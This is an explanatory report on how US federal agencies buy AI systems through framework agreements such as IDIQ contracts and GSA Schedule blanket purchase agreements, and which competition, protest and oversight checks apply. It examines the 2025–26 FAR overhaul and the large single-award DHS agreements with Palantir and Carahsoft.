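# Framework contracts and the oversight of AI bought by government agencies

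## What framework agreements are and where an AI purchase is checked

A framework agreement is a standing arrangement in which a government buyer and one or more suppliers settle the main terms once. Officials then place orders under the agreement without running a new procurement each time. Most US federal contract money is already spent this way, on office furniture as well as software. Agencies now also buy artificial intelligence this way, including chatbots, facial matching software and tools that help draft disaster plans.

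Buying through a framework agreement matters for oversight because purchasing rules attach checks to particular steps: the public call for offers, the choice of a winner, the signing of terms and the end date. Some of these steps happen when officials set up the agreement, perhaps years before anyone has a particular AI system in mind. Others happen when an agency places an order, and a few may never happen. The type of agreement partly determines which steps still take place.

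### Two steps: the agreement and the order

In an invented example, the Benefits Office, a federal agency with forty branches, wants software that reads incoming disability claims and moves the urgent ones to the front of the queue. It plans to try the software in one branch and extend it to the others if the trial goes well. Two years earlier, its parent department signed a five-year agreement with four technology firms for "data analysis services". Nobody mentioned disability claims at the time. The Benefits Office writes a description of the work, asks the four firms for offers, and places a $400,000 order with one of them.

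The department's agreement is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract. The department knew it would need data analysis but not how much or when, so the contract leaves amounts and dates to later orders. The government must buy a stated minimum, say $50,000 from each firm, and the orders together may not exceed a stated maximum, called the ceiling, say $50 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example, in which five vendors share a $10 million ceiling and ordering stops when the term ends or the orders add up to that sum.

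A ceiling allows an agency to place orders but doesn't commit any money. Each order authorizes work and creates an obligation, a sum the government has legally committed. The Benefits Office's first order obligates $400,000, or 0.8% of the ceiling. A headline about a "$50 million AI contract" would overstate that purchase more than a hundredfold, though it would accurately show how large the purchase could become.

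Four firms hold the contract, which makes it a multiple-award contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, therefore requires the agency to give each firm a "fair opportunity" to compete for the order. Under a single-award contract, the agency sends all its orders to one firm. The FAR prefers multiple awards. In *Indefinite Delivery, Indefinite Quantity Contracts* (2024), the Congressional Research Service noted that the head of an agency must approve in writing any single-award IDIQ contract above $100 million.

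The order also has to fit the agreement. The Defense Acquisition University's guide for Pentagon buyers, *Indefinite-Delivery Contracts / IDIQ Contracts*, tells them to confirm that an order falls within the agreement's scope, period, ceiling and ordering terms. Buyers can check the last three by looking up a date, a sum or a clause, but scope takes judgement. Somebody at the Benefits Office has to decide whether ranking disabled people's claims counts as "data analysis services".

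The best-known framework in federal purchasing is the Schedule (in full, the Multiple Award Schedule or Federal Supply Schedule), a catalogue of pre-approved vendors and prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs it. Each catalogue entry is based on a Schedule contract, an IDIQ contract that GSA has awarded and that any federal agency may order from. A government-wide acquisition contract is a similar IDIQ contract for information technology that one agency awards for all the others to use.

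A blanket purchase agreement (BPA) fixes prices and terms for repeated purchases from one or more vendors, but it is not a contract and does not oblige anyone to buy. If the Benefits Office had found its software on the Schedule and expected to order it branch by branch, it could have set up a BPA with the vendor and ordered under that. The purchase would then involve a Schedule contract, a BPA under that contract and an order under the BPA, each with its own date and paperwork. GSA would be responsible for the Schedule contract, and the Benefits Office for the BPA and the order.

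### The checks on an ordinary purchase

If the Benefits Office had run a new procurement, it would have started from the beginning. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, divides the work into three phases. Before the award, officials define the requirement, plan, and prepare the call for offers. During the award, they evaluate offers, negotiate, and choose. After the award, they monitor the vendor's performance and eventually close the contract. Nine checks are spread across these phases, and the contracting officer, who negotiates and signs for the government, is involved in most of them.

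| Check | Who performs it in a new procurement | Where it falls when the agency places an order |
|---|---|---|
| Stated need | The office that will use the system writes the requirement | With the order, but inside the agreement's scope |
| Market research | That office and the contracting officer survey what vendors sell | Mostly at set-up; for the order, a look at what the agreement's holders offer |
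| Competition | Vendors bid; the contracting officer and evaluators choose | At set-up for a place on the agreement, then among the holders if there are several |
| Contract terms | The contracting officer, with lawyers and privacy and data staff | Mostly at set-up; an order adds only what the agreement allows |
| Testing | The agency's technical staff, before the award and during use | With the order, when the agency knows the actual use |
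| Security authorization | A designated agency official accepts the risk and signs before the system goes live | Before the system goes live, as in a new procurement |
| Protest | A losing vendor complains to GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | At set-up; for IDIQ orders, generally only above a dollar threshold |
| Public notice | The contracting officer publishes the opportunity and the award | At set-up; an order usually needs no new public call |
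| Expiry | The end date forces the contracting officer to decide whether to buy again | Twice: the last day for ordering and the last day of the order's own work |

The protest differs from the other eight checks because a competitor pays for it and gains from finding a mistake. The others rely on officials of the buying government to scrutinize their own purchase, with some help from rival bidders in the competition. An arrangement that narrows both competition and protest therefore removes most of the outside checking, even if every internal form is complete.

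Testing and security authorization depend more on the AI system than on the contract used to buy it. Under M-25-22, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, an agency should get security authorization before deployment whichever contract it used, but OMB only encourages testing before the award. That difference would matter to the Benefits Office because its software would probably count as high-impact AI, OMB's term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

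The first check, a stated need, can fail without anyone breaking a rule. GSA itself bought building-maintenance tracking software that came with a customer service chatbot. GSA officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that GSA had not asked for it. GAO does not blame the type of contract, and the same thing could happen in a new procurement. But when a broad agreement is already in place, officials have one fewer occasion to ask whether the agency wants an AI system.

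### Why agencies buy AI this way

The main attraction of framework agreements is speed, because an order skips the drafting, solicitation and award of a new contract. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the FAR can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals, and that at that pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. Officials at all five agencies in the review complained that traditional timetables are poorly suited to how fast AI develops.

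The agency that sets up the agreement spends that time earlier, though. The saving goes to the agencies that order later, provided that the first agency finishes the setup. The Defense Acquisition University lists the long lead time of new IDIQ contracts among their drawbacks. An extreme example is CIO-SP4, a government-wide technology contract worth up to $50 billion. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked for offers in May 2021, then faced years of litigation. Smith (2026), in *HHS to Sunset All NITAAC GWACs in October*, reports 350 protest filings in fiscal year 2023 alone. NIH cancelled the contract without opening it for orders.

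GAO's cases include both routes. The Department of Homeland Security used the Schedule to buy generative AI that helps local communities write parts of their disaster plans, and Veterans Affairs ordered medical software with AI features from a Schedule vendor. For a system that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers, Veterans Affairs considered the Schedule but then awarded a new contract to a single vendor. GAO picked its 13 acquisitions for variety, so they can't be used to estimate what share of federal AI is bought through existing agreements.

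In fiscal year 2024, agencies put about 57% of defence contract dollars and 63% of other contract dollars through IDIQ contracts, BPAs and similar arrangements, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Defense accounts for roughly 60% of all contract spending, which totals more than $750 billion, so the combined share is about three dollars in five. The underlying government data do not separate IDIQ contracts from BPAs, and neither percentage is specific to AI. Still, the figures show that a Benefits Office using an existing agreement to buy its claims software would be following normal practice.

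### The push towards GSA

Framework agreements were thus the usual route well before 2025, but the Trump administration's orders that year changed who runs them. In *Eliminating Waste and Saving Taxpayer Dollars by Consolidating Procurement* (Executive Order 14240, 20 March 2025), the President put federal spending on common goods and services at about $490 billion a year and moved to consolidate their purchase in GSA. According to the White House's fact sheet, agency heads were to send GSA proposals for handing over their purchasing. For information technology, the President went further and directed OMB to make GSA the executive agent, in effect the manager, for all government-wide contracts. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Consolidating Certain Procurements* (2025) that GSA was also to find and eliminate duplicate contracts, which put the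 big technology contracts of NASA and NIH in doubt.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, followed on 18 July 2025 with memorandum M-25-31, *Consolidating Federal Procurement Activities*. Under the memorandum, agencies should make more use of central contracts and GSA should take over purchasing work that agencies now do themselves, according to Arnold & Porter's *OMB Issues Guidance to Support Smart Aggressive Consolidation* (2025). Only 20% of the nearly $500 billion was going through GSA's contracts at the time, according to Washington Technology's *New OMB memo lays out GSA's plan to consolidate contracts* (2025). That leaves roughly $400 billion a year that the administration could still move. GSA had meanwhile begun OneGov, its programme for negotiating government-wide prices directly with technology companies, including AI developers.

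The closures came in 2026. FedScoop reported that in February NIH told vendors CIO-SP4 was "now redundant to existing GSA solutions". In June its contracting centre, NITAAC, announced the end of the contracts that CIO-SP4 was meant to replace. Agencies could place new orders until 29 October 2026, and work under any order placed from 8 June onwards must finish by the end of 2028. Because of this double expiry, shown in the table, an agency that ordered an AI service in the last week could keep using it for two more years under an agreement closed to new orders. In a farewell message, *Supporting Customers Through the Next Chapter*, NITAAC reported more than $60 billion in obligations and over 10,000 task orders.

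NASA's contract has survived so far. GSA was negotiating to take it over in May 2025, according to Federal News Network's *GSA in negotiations with NASA to take over SEWP contract* (2025), but in June 2026 NASA (2026) announced awards for the sixth generation, SEWP VI, and told agencies to expect to send requests for quotes from 1 November. Consolidation has been uneven, but the direction for AI is still fairly clear. As other agencies' contracts close, more technology buying falls under terms that GSA wrote. The protections in a GSA agreement, and any gaps in them, would then apply to many agencies at once.

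### The rewriting of the FAR

While GSA was consolidating contracts, the administration began rewriting the FAR. Executive Order 14275, of 15 April 2025, called for a FAR that keeps only what statute requires or what is otherwise necessary for simplicity, a sound procurement system, or economic and national security. The FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the regulation, took the unusual step of posting replacement text, called model deviations, on a government website before formal rulemaking. The National Law Review explains that agencies then had 30 days to adopt the text through class deviations, which are standing departures from the codified rules, and virtually all of them did.

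Formal rulemaking started only on 23 June 2026, when OMB (2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules. Eight of the twelve proposed rules had been released by 18 September, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), and comments on the second batch were due by 19 October. By then, federal buyers had worked under much of the new text for about a year.

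Some of the changes directly affect the nine checks. In *Part 8*, the codified FAR listed the Schedule and government-wide contracts among the non-mandatory sources, which agencies should consider but need not use. The first replacement text, as GSA summarized it, made contracts with OMB's "best-in-class" label mandatory. On 29 August 2025, OMB's procurement policy office softened this requirement. According to the Department of Transportation's amended deviation, only a new class of "required use" contracts will be compulsory, while best-in-class contracts may get priority. In many cases, agencies can therefore still run their own competitions for AI systems, though they will have to explain their choice more fully than before.

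The rules for ordering from the Schedule are also moving from the FAR to GSA's own regulation, and GSA published its proposed version on 22 September 2026. GSA collects a fee on Schedule sales, which brings in millions of dollars a year according to the law firm Taft's *Everything Old is New Again*. Under the new rules, GSA would run the catalogue, earn money from it and write its ordering procedures. This may work well, because GSA still has to take public comments on the procedures and knows the Schedule better than anybody. But anyone tracing how a Schedule order for AI passed its competition check will have to look outside the FAR.

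The June proposals would also make two smaller changes. They would fold the FAR part on market research into the part on acquisition planning, as ASA's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) notes. They would also make it optional for agencies to announce contract awards above $5.5 million, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026).

### Agreements outside the FAR

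Some AI deals use other transaction agreements, which resemble framework agreements but are generally not subject to the FAR. Congress has authorized certain agencies to sign them. The Department of Defense may use them for research, for prototypes and, under certain conditions, for production that follows from a prototype. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a $200 million ceiling, to speed the adoption of advanced AI across the department. The ceilings total $800 million, but here too they don't show how much the department has obligated.

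These agreements are attractive because they are flexible. Companies that rarely sell to the government worry about their intellectual property, the wait for an award and the special accounting systems that federal contracts can require, and GAO accepts that the agreements may ease these worries. But the flexibility weakens the contract terms check. Officials may include, change or leave out clauses that would be compulsory in an ordinary contract, so the protections in each deal depend on what its negotiators asked for. GAO had earlier found that such agreements risk less accountability and transparency than contracts under the FAR.

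They are also harder to count. The Congressional Research Service leaves them out of its totals for contract spending because they are not in the federal procurement database it relies on and are not subject to the same reporting requirements. The Benefits Office could not sign one unless Congress had given it the authority. In practice, a civilian agency like that chooses between a new procurement and an order under an agreement somebody else has already signed.

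## When and how vendors compete

An AI vendor that sells through a framework agreement may face competition when an agency sets up the agreement, when an official places an order, at both points, or at neither. This depends on the kind of agreement, how many vendors hold it, and how much the agency plans to spend.

The competition rules depend on two thresholds, which have been $15,000 and $350,000 since October 2025. Up to the lower one, the micro-purchase threshold, an official may buy from any Schedule vendor that meets the need. Between the two, surveying three vendors' catalogues is enough for a clearly defined product at a fixed price. Above the upper one, the simplified acquisition threshold, the official must invite quotes more widely or explain in writing why not. The Benefits Office's $400,000 order for claims software would fall just above the upper threshold.

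### Setting up a blanket purchase agreement

Suppose the Benefits Office wants a $2 million BPA under the Schedule. Agencies now follow GSA's *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule*, which gives the contracting officer two ways to invite vendors. She can post a request for quotes on eBuy, GSA's online system for Schedule vendors, or send it to as many suitable vendors as practicable, enough to expect at least three quotes. If fewer than three arrive, she records why she could find no more. The request must describe the work and the basis for choosing, and she must judge every quote on that basis.

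She may skip the invitation on five grounds:

- The need is unusually urgent.
- Only one source can supply something unique or highly specialized.
- The work follows logically from an order that vendors already competed for.
- The agency owes a vendor a guaranteed minimum.
- A law names the source.

The uniqueness ground suits AI software especially well because two AI platforms rarely have the same features. An office that writes its requirement around the platform it already uses will tend to find that no other vendor meets it.

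The overhaul barely changed the invitation step, but it removed several rules that discouraged agencies from settling on one vendor. Those rules remain in the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Supply Schedules* (2026), though agencies have told their buyers to use the new text instead, as DHS did in *FAR Class Deviation 25-20*. The codified version requires contracting officers to prefer multiple-award BPAs "to the maximum extent practicable" and limits a single-award BPA to one year, with up to four one-year options.

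A single-award BPA above $150 million also needed a written determination from the agency head. The threshold was $100 million until the 2025 inflation adjustment. The agency head had to find that the orders were too closely related to split, that the BPA provided only for firm-fixed-price orders at prices it had already set, that only one source could do the work at a reasonable price, or that exceptional circumstances made a single award necessary in the public interest.

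GSA's procedures include neither the preference nor the determination. *A Revolutionary Overhaul of the FSS Ordering Procedures* (2025), a summary by the Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, lists the removal of restrictions on single-award BPAs among the changes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*, noted that the largest single-award BPAs no longer need senior approval. GSA kept the annual review, in which an official must decide in writing whether the BPA is still the best value, and added a check that buyers are following the BPA's ordering procedures.

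The overhaul also reduced the paperwork for sole-source purchases. The codified FAR lists eleven items for a justification above the simplified acquisition threshold, including the estimated value, the market research and any steps the agency could take to increase competition for the next purchase. The contracting officer can approve justifications up to $900,000. An agency's competition advocate, an official who promotes competition, approves those up to $20 million, and the head of the purchasing office those up to $90 million. Above that, a civilian agency needs approval from its senior procurement executive. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) had raised the same dollar limits for ordinary contracts, where the top level previously began at $75 million.

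GSA's procedures require only "sufficient detail and supporting rationale". They still require approval but don't specify which official must give it, so each agency's own rules now determine that.

The State Department's *Brand Name Justification* (2025), written in the older format, shows why the longer list was useful. It supports a department-wide blanket purchase agreement with Palantir, whose software combines an organization's databases and runs analysis and AI tools on the combined data. Palantir's Foundry platform already supported StateChat, a chatbot with tens of thousands of users at the department. In August 2024, officials asked industry what else could meet State's full set of AI requirements and received 42 responses.

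State rejected 19 responses for not addressing its questions, 21 for failing mandatory requirements and two for failing other technical requirements, which accounts for all 42. Yet it then describes a closer review of "the remaining three vendor responses", after which only Palantir qualified. The categories may overlap, or the count may be wrong. An outsider can't tell from the document how close the nearest rivals came to qualifying.

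State's argument has mixed merit. The department needed software cleared for secret-level data, a hard requirement that rules out many products. It also wanted one product to provide every capability, which ruled out combinations of products that might have done the same work. And it described "continued access" to a platform its bureaus were already building on. An incumbent will usually win a comparison on those terms.

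The State Department planned to post the document under a codified rule for brand-name purchases, which required an agency to publish its reasons with the request for quotes, before the award. The department promised to consider any responses when making future purchases. Under GSA's current procedures, an agency that invites several resellers to quote for one brand only has to put its reasons in the file. If it asks only one source, it must publish them, but can do so up to 14 days after the award.

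### Competing for the order

Once a BPA is in place, whether vendors compete again depends on how many of them hold it. Under a single-award BPA, the Benefits Office would send its $400,000 order straight to the vendor. Any competition the agency held when it set up the BPA has to cover every later order, including orders for AI products that did not exist at the time.

Under a multiple-award BPA, the holders can compete for each order. The codified FAR required an official to send any request above the simplified acquisition threshold to every holder offering the product or service, and to consider every response fairly. GSA now lets the official approach "as many BPA holders as practicable", but she must add a note to the file if she asks fewer than three qualified ones. On a BPA with ten holders, she could ask four qualified holders and write nothing about the other six. Smaller orders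 follow whatever procedure the BPA sets.

Competition for orders under multiple-award IDIQ contracts has firmer protection because Congress wrote much of it into statute. The fair opportunity rule applies to orders above the micro-purchase threshold, with much the same exceptions as for Schedule purchases. For orders above $5 million, a figure that regulators adjust for inflation, the agency must also give contract holders a clear statement of the requirement, the main evaluation factors and a reasonable time to respond. It must also record why it chose the winner and offer the losers a debriefing. A rule in the Federal Register (2011) extended stronger order competition to Schedule purchases and required agencies that skipped it on larger orders to publish their reasons within 14 days.

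The law also makes it harder to choose a single vendor for an IDIQ contract. The overhauled FAR keeps the preference for multiple awards, according to Defense Acquisition University's *IDIQ — Single Award*. For a single award above $150 million, the agency head must still make a written determination on one of the four grounds that also used to apply to BPAs. If the ground is the public interest, the agency head must notify Congress within 30 days.

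An agency can put $1 billion of AI software under a single-award Schedule BPA without the agency head's signature, but a single-award IDIQ contract of the same size would need one. Legally, the two differ because a BPA does not commit the government to buy anything. The effect on a competing vendor is much the same, because the orders go to another company for five years.

| Step | Codified FAR | Current procedures |
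|---|---|---|
| Inviting vendors to a BPA above $350,000 | eBuy posting, or enough vendors to expect three quotes | The same |
| One holder or several | Preference for several | No preference |
| Single-award BPA above $150 million | Written determination by the agency head | None required |
| Length of a single-award BPA | One year, plus up to four one-year options | Whatever ordering period the BPA sets |
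| Order above $350,000 under a multiple-award BPA | Request goes to every holder | Every holder, or as many as practicable |
| Approval of a sole-source BPA | Four levels, rising with value | Required, but the approving official is unnamed |
| Single-award IDIQ contract above $150 million | Written determination by the agency head | The same |

Awarding a contract to several vendors does not guarantee that the work will be spread among them. *DHS Shut Out Firms From $37 Billion Border Contract, Suit Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Posillico Civil, in a lawsuit over the border construction contract, alleges that two firms received about 73% of the value of orders. This is one disappointed company's allegation about construction work, and the two firms could have won most of the money by making the best offers. But vendors who expect to lose may stop bidding, leaving the agency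 with a multiple-award contract that works much like a single-award one.

### The Palantir agreement at Homeland Security

On 12 February 2026, DHS signed a five-year blanket purchase agreement with Palantir, capped at $1 billion. Agencies including Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Emergency Management Agency can order from it, SiliconANGLE reported in *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI and data* (2026). The outlet expected them to use Palantir's platforms for investigative case management, threat identification and planning, and to apply machine learning to enforcement, biometric, financial and travel records.

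DHS's entry in the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's contract database, seems to contradict itself. FPDS (2026) lists the extent of competition as "Full and Open Competition" but the entry for limited sources as "Only One Source - Other". DHS recorded one offer.

Both entries can be correct because the two fields record different facts. GSA keeps the Schedule open to any vendor that meets its conditions, and Palantir holds a Schedule contract. The law treats buying through the Schedule as a competitive procedure, so under the codified FAR a BPA that follows the Schedule rules counts as issued through full and open competition. GSA's current procedures follow the same principle. The first field reflects that legal status. The second records that DHS used an exception within those rules and considered one source, so Palantir did not have to beat another vendor on product or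 price to get this BPA.

Anyone who measures competition from the database using the first field alone would count the whole $1 billion as competed. HigherGov (2026), a commercial site that republishes contract data, describes the DHS BPA as "awarded full & open", with one bid received. It gives the same label to a single-award Palantir BPA worth up to $300 million, which the Department of Agriculture signed in March 2026. In December 2025, the department had posted a sole-source notice for what appears to be the same agreement (HigherGov, *Sole Source Justification for USDA NFSAP Implementation BPA*, 2025).

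DHS had chosen Palantir well before the award. Its 2025 purchasing forecast, reproduced in HigherGov's *Palantir BPA*, named the company and put the value above $100 million. Officials expected to request quotes on 4 September and make the award 19 days later. DHS may have done market research before the forecast, but a competitor who saw that Palantir was named would have had little reason to prepare an offer.

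DHS posted the justification on 14 May 2026, 91 days after the award, according to Govly's *DHS Blanket Purchase Agreement for Palantir Investigative Case Management System* (2026). The normal limit is 14 days, or 30 for urgent purchases. In 2025 DHS published a justification for ServiceNow software licences 45 days after the award and attributed the delay to the government shutdown, according to SamSearch (2025). One agency did meet the deadline for an earlier federal order of Palantir licences, posting the *Limited Source Justification* (2024) five days after the award.

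Govly's summary also suggests that the agreement is broader than the reasons given for it. The summary describes a need for an investigative case management system, with biometric integration, unified search and a high-level cloud security clearance, to be ready by September 2026. The BPA covers Palantir licences, maintenance and implementation for the whole department. Palantir may well be the only company that can meet the case management requirement, but that would not show that it is the only one that can support, for example, disaster logistics. Under a multiple-award BPA, the emergency managers could have checked whether rival vendors could do that work when they placed their own order.

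DHS started this purchase while the rules were changing. The request for quotes has a fiscal year 2025 number, and DHS signed four months into fiscal year 2026. If the older text governed, the Secretary had to make a written determination, but under the new text nobody at that level had to sign. No determination appears in the public listings.

Palantir has itself gained from stricter scrutiny of single-vendor decisions. In 2016 it challenged the Army's plan to have one contractor develop a new intelligence system. GAO accepted the plan, but the Court of Federal Claims rejected it because commercial software already met most of the requirements and the Army had not looked hard enough at what vendors sold. An appeals court agreed in 2018. The Public Contracting Institute's *IDIQ Contracting* (2023), a set of training course notes, includes the case among those on single awards.

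By mid-2026 DHS had obligated $104.9 million through the BPA, about a tenth of the ceiling, according to HigherGov. The orders placed by then could reach $186.2 million if the department exercises all their options.

### The Carahsoft agreement

Five months after the Palantir award, DHS gave a much larger single-award BPA to Carahsoft, a software reseller. The agreement took effect on 20 July 2026 and runs to July 2031. Carahsoft's page *DHS* lists a ceiling of $2.7 billion, includes artificial intelligence in the scope, and names 14 parts of the department as eligible buyers. DHS's estimate, in its *Enterprise License (Carahsoft) BPA Ordering Guide* (2026), is $2.6 billion.

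DHS published its sole-source justification in the third week of October, about three months into the agreement. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS consolidates software purchasing under $2.7B Carahsoft contract*, reports that the BPA covers products from more than 70 manufacturers for which Carahsoft is the sole distributor. That weakens the objection that DHS should have invited other resellers to quote, since inviting them would achieve nothing if they could not supply the products.

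In the justification, DHS argued that one agreement "reduces procurement cycle times, streamlines order processing, and lowers administrative burden". It also expected to standardize its main software platforms, track usage and renewals, and get volume discounts. These are real advantages over "multiple one-off orders across different vehicles", the alternative DHS used for comparison, but a BPA with several resellers would also have fixed terms, cut paperwork and let the chief information officer see spending. These reasons support having a BPA more strongly than they support giving it to a single company.

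In a 2004 case about an IDIQ contract, cited in the Public Contracting Institute's notes, GAO found that the cost and time of running competitions among several holders did not justify a single award. That ruling does not bind a Schedule BPA, and the old determination would not have been much of an obstacle to the Carahsoft agreement either. The agreement uses firm fixed prices, so if it also fixes the price of each product, it would have met one of the four grounds. DHS would have needed the Secretary's signature but not a competition.

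For AI, the more important choice is between products, and DHS offices now make that choice when they place an order. An office first looks for the software it needs in Carahsoft's vendor list and discount table, then asks Carahsoft for a quote. It does not need a separate acquisition plan or an entry in the purchasing forecast, because DHS did the planning when it set up the BPA. But each order needs a brand-name justification, so an office that picks one company's chatbot should have to explain why the others on the list would not meet its needs.

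How well this works will depend on the quality of those explanations. The people writing them want the product, and the guide directs them to a supplier that gets the sale whichever product they choose. Buyers don't have to request quotes from any competing manufacturer. They must normally use the BPA for anything on its list, so they can't easily compare Carahsoft's price with other suppliers' prices.

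A DHS office may also ask to add any item in Carahsoft's Schedule contract to the list, and the BPA's managers decide whether it fits the scope. A new AI tool could then reach the whole department through a contract modification and an order, with no public invitation at either step.

### How often agencies buy without competition

In 2009, long before agencies began buying generative AI, GAO reported that agencies were using BPAs much more but missing opportunities for competition and savings. Officials seldom invited further competition when they placed orders. The codified FAR's rules for orders under multiple-award BPAs came later and did not apply to agreements made on or before 16 May 2011. Agencies may now invite only some of the BPA holders to compete, which loosens one of those rules.

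GAO's 2017 study found that IDIQ contracts accounted for about a third of federal contract obligations in fiscal years 2011 to 2015. The Public Contracting Institute reports that roughly 60% of that money went through single-award contracts, which have one holder. This implies that single-award IDIQ contracts made up about a fifth of all federal contract spending. GAO's 2018 study found that IDIQ contracts accounted for about 40% of the Department of Defense's contract obligations in fiscal years 2015 to 2017. Around three quarters of that went through single-award contracts, or some 30% of the department's contract spending.

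An agency can hold a full competition for a single-award contract, so these shares don't show how much the government bought without competition. GAO reviewed 18 single-award IDIQ contracts in 2017 and found that the Department of Defense had awarded 10 of them without competition, according to the Congressional Research Service. That sample is too small for a reliable rate, and the military buys many items, such as spare parts for one aircraft, that only one company can make.

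None of these counts separates AI from other purchases, and most of the data are about a decade old. GAO's 2026 review does concern AI, but its 13 acquisitions can't establish a rate either. The older studies do show that agencies sent large sums through single-award arrangements even when the rules discouraged them, so the loss of the BPA preference and the agency head's determination removes restraints that were already modest. The State, DHS and Agriculture agreements with Palantir show that AI buyers use the single-source route for very large sums, but not how often they do so.

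### What speed and central buying can justify

Veterans Affairs officials told GAO about contract awards that took two years. That wait is the strongest practical argument for framework agreements, but the officials were talking about new contracts under the FAR. Once a BPA or IDIQ contract has several holders, a contracting officer can send them a request, compare their quotes and place an order without starting again. Requests for quotes under the Schedule do not require a formal evaluation plan or scores. The two-year figure is a good reason to use existing agreements, but it does not settle whether their holders should compete for each order.

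State had a more specific reason for using GSA's Schedule. Its officials were worried about the future of the NASA and NIH technology contracts, whose expected replacements were uncertain when the new BPA was due. This explains why they chose the Schedule, but not why they chose Palantir.

Central buying may also save money. Wilkinson reports that DHS expected to save at least $142 million in the first year of another department-wide effort, its cloud computing purchases. The estimate is the department's own, and it concerns cloud services, which several large companies sell in similar forms.

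The best-known independent evidence comes from Italy, where a national purchasing agency, Consip, at times offered some standardized goods at centrally negotiated prices. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) compared what public bodies paid for such goods. The comparison helped to separate two kinds of overpayment. Active waste benefits the official, as in corruption, while passive waste benefits nobody and comes from poor skills or burdensome rules.

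Some public bodies paid consistently more than others for equivalent goods, and passive waste accounted for 83% of the estimated waste. A central agreement can help reduce passive waste by letting offices with little purchasing skill use prices that specialists have negotiated. The same reasoning supports GSA's role in buying AI. Few branch offices know a fair price for a language model, and someone who buys one chatbot subscription a year has little chance to learn.

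The comparison fits office chatbots sold per user closely, since large vendors offer similar ones. It fits software like Palantir's less well, because each agency builds its own data structures and workflows on the platform. The Italian economists could compare prices because they could tell when two offices had bought the same thing. That is harder with AI platforms, since two agencies may buy platforms with the same name but pay mostly for different things.

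Consip also negotiated through competitive tenders, so its prices came from competition among suppliers as well as from central negotiation. An agency that skips the tender keeps the standard terms and lower administrative costs, but needs another way to test the price. GSA has already found Schedule prices fair and reasonable, so its procedures don't require a buyer to check them again for a particular order or BPA. State relied partly on that finding and partly on discounts it expected from buying in volume. An agency with only one vendor's quote has no rival offer to compare those discounts with.

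## Who can challenge an order

A vendor that thinks an agency broke the competition rules can file a bid protest, a formal challenge to a contract decision. It can file with GAO, which also audits agencies, or with the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims against the US government, including contract disputes. The vendor can protest even if no official has noticed the mistake, and it often knows the market better than the people who made the purchase.

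### What a protest can do

Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, only an "interested party" may file a protest. An interested party is a company that bid, or was in a position to bid, and stands to lose money directly from the decision.

A prompt protest at GAO also pauses the purchase. If the vendor files before the award, the agency generally can't make the award until GAO has decided. If GAO notifies the agency within 10 days after the award, or within five days of a required debriefing, the agency must suspend the work. Senior officials can override the suspension for urgent reasons. GAO has 100 days to rule and reported in November 2026 that it had met that deadline in every case that year.

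The agency must hand over its records of the decision. The protester's lawyers may see confidential parts if they promise not to share them with the client, and GAO publishes its ruling with the trade secrets removed. GAO can recommend a new evaluation, a new competition or payment of the protester's costs. It can't compel an agency to comply, but it must tell Congress when an agency refuses. The Court of Federal Claims can issue binding orders.

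An Air Force purchase of satellite terminals shows why the suspension matters. GAO (2025) told Congress that the Air Force had required certified equipment at the time of the offer, then placed a $180 million order for a terminal that was not yet fully certified. ATP Gov, a losing bidder, had offered a certified one for $300 million and said it would have proposed a better product had it known the rule was flexible. GAO agreed with ATP. But ATP had filed too late for an automatic suspension, so the winner kept working, and the Air Force refused to reopen the competition because of the cost and delay. That was the only refusal in fiscal year 2025, and there were none in 2026.

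The same deadline weakens challenges to sole-source purchases under the Schedule. An agency has 14 days to publish its reasons, four days longer than a competitor has to file a protest that stops the work. DHS posted its Palantir justification long after both periods had ended. A competitor who first learned of the purchase from that posting could still have protested, but Palantir would have kept working in the meantime.

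### The 1994 bar and its exceptions

Thornton (2002), in *Fine-Tuning Acquisition Reform's Favorite Procurement Vehicle, the Indefinite Delivery Contract*, reports that GAO auditors found in the mid-1970s that task order contracts violated "the spirit of competition". Congress nevertheless encouraged them in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. The act favoured contracts held by several vendors and barred most protests over the orders placed under them, though vendors could still protest when the agency set up the contract. Reformers wanted contracting officers to use their judgement as a commercial buyer would.

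Thornton, then an Army procurement lawyer, wrote that the reforms had brought measured benefits but audits had found widespread sole-source ordering and work outside the contracts' scope. Agencies were putting huge amounts of work into contracts with several holders, then placing orders without seeking competing offers. She recommended better guidance, more limits and a stronger role for contracting officers.

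The 1994 act lets a vendor protest an order that goes beyond the scope, period or maximum value of the contract. In 2008 Congress also allowed protests of orders above $10 million. That threshold still applies to civilian agencies, but Congress raised it to $25 million for the Department of Defense in 2016 and to $35 million in 2024. Only GAO can hear protests allowed only because of an order's size. For smaller orders, a vendor can complain to the agency's ombudsman, a senior official who must be independent of the contracting officer but works for the same agency.

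Some orders are therefore subject to strong competition rules that outsiders usually can't enforce. A $9 million civilian order is large enough for the fuller rules on evaluation and debriefing, but a losing bidder who learns at the debriefing that the agency ignored its own evaluation factors usually can't protest. The same applies to a $30 million order at the Department of Defense.

A vendor can protest a Schedule order of any size, including an order under a Schedule BPA. GAO and the Court of Federal Claims have read the bar in the 1994 act as covering only contracts made under that act's rules for task and delivery orders, and the Schedule rests on older, separate authority.

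| Decision | Can a vendor protest? |
|---|---|
| Award of a new contract, an IDIQ contract or a Schedule BPA | Yes, at GAO or the Court of Federal Claims |
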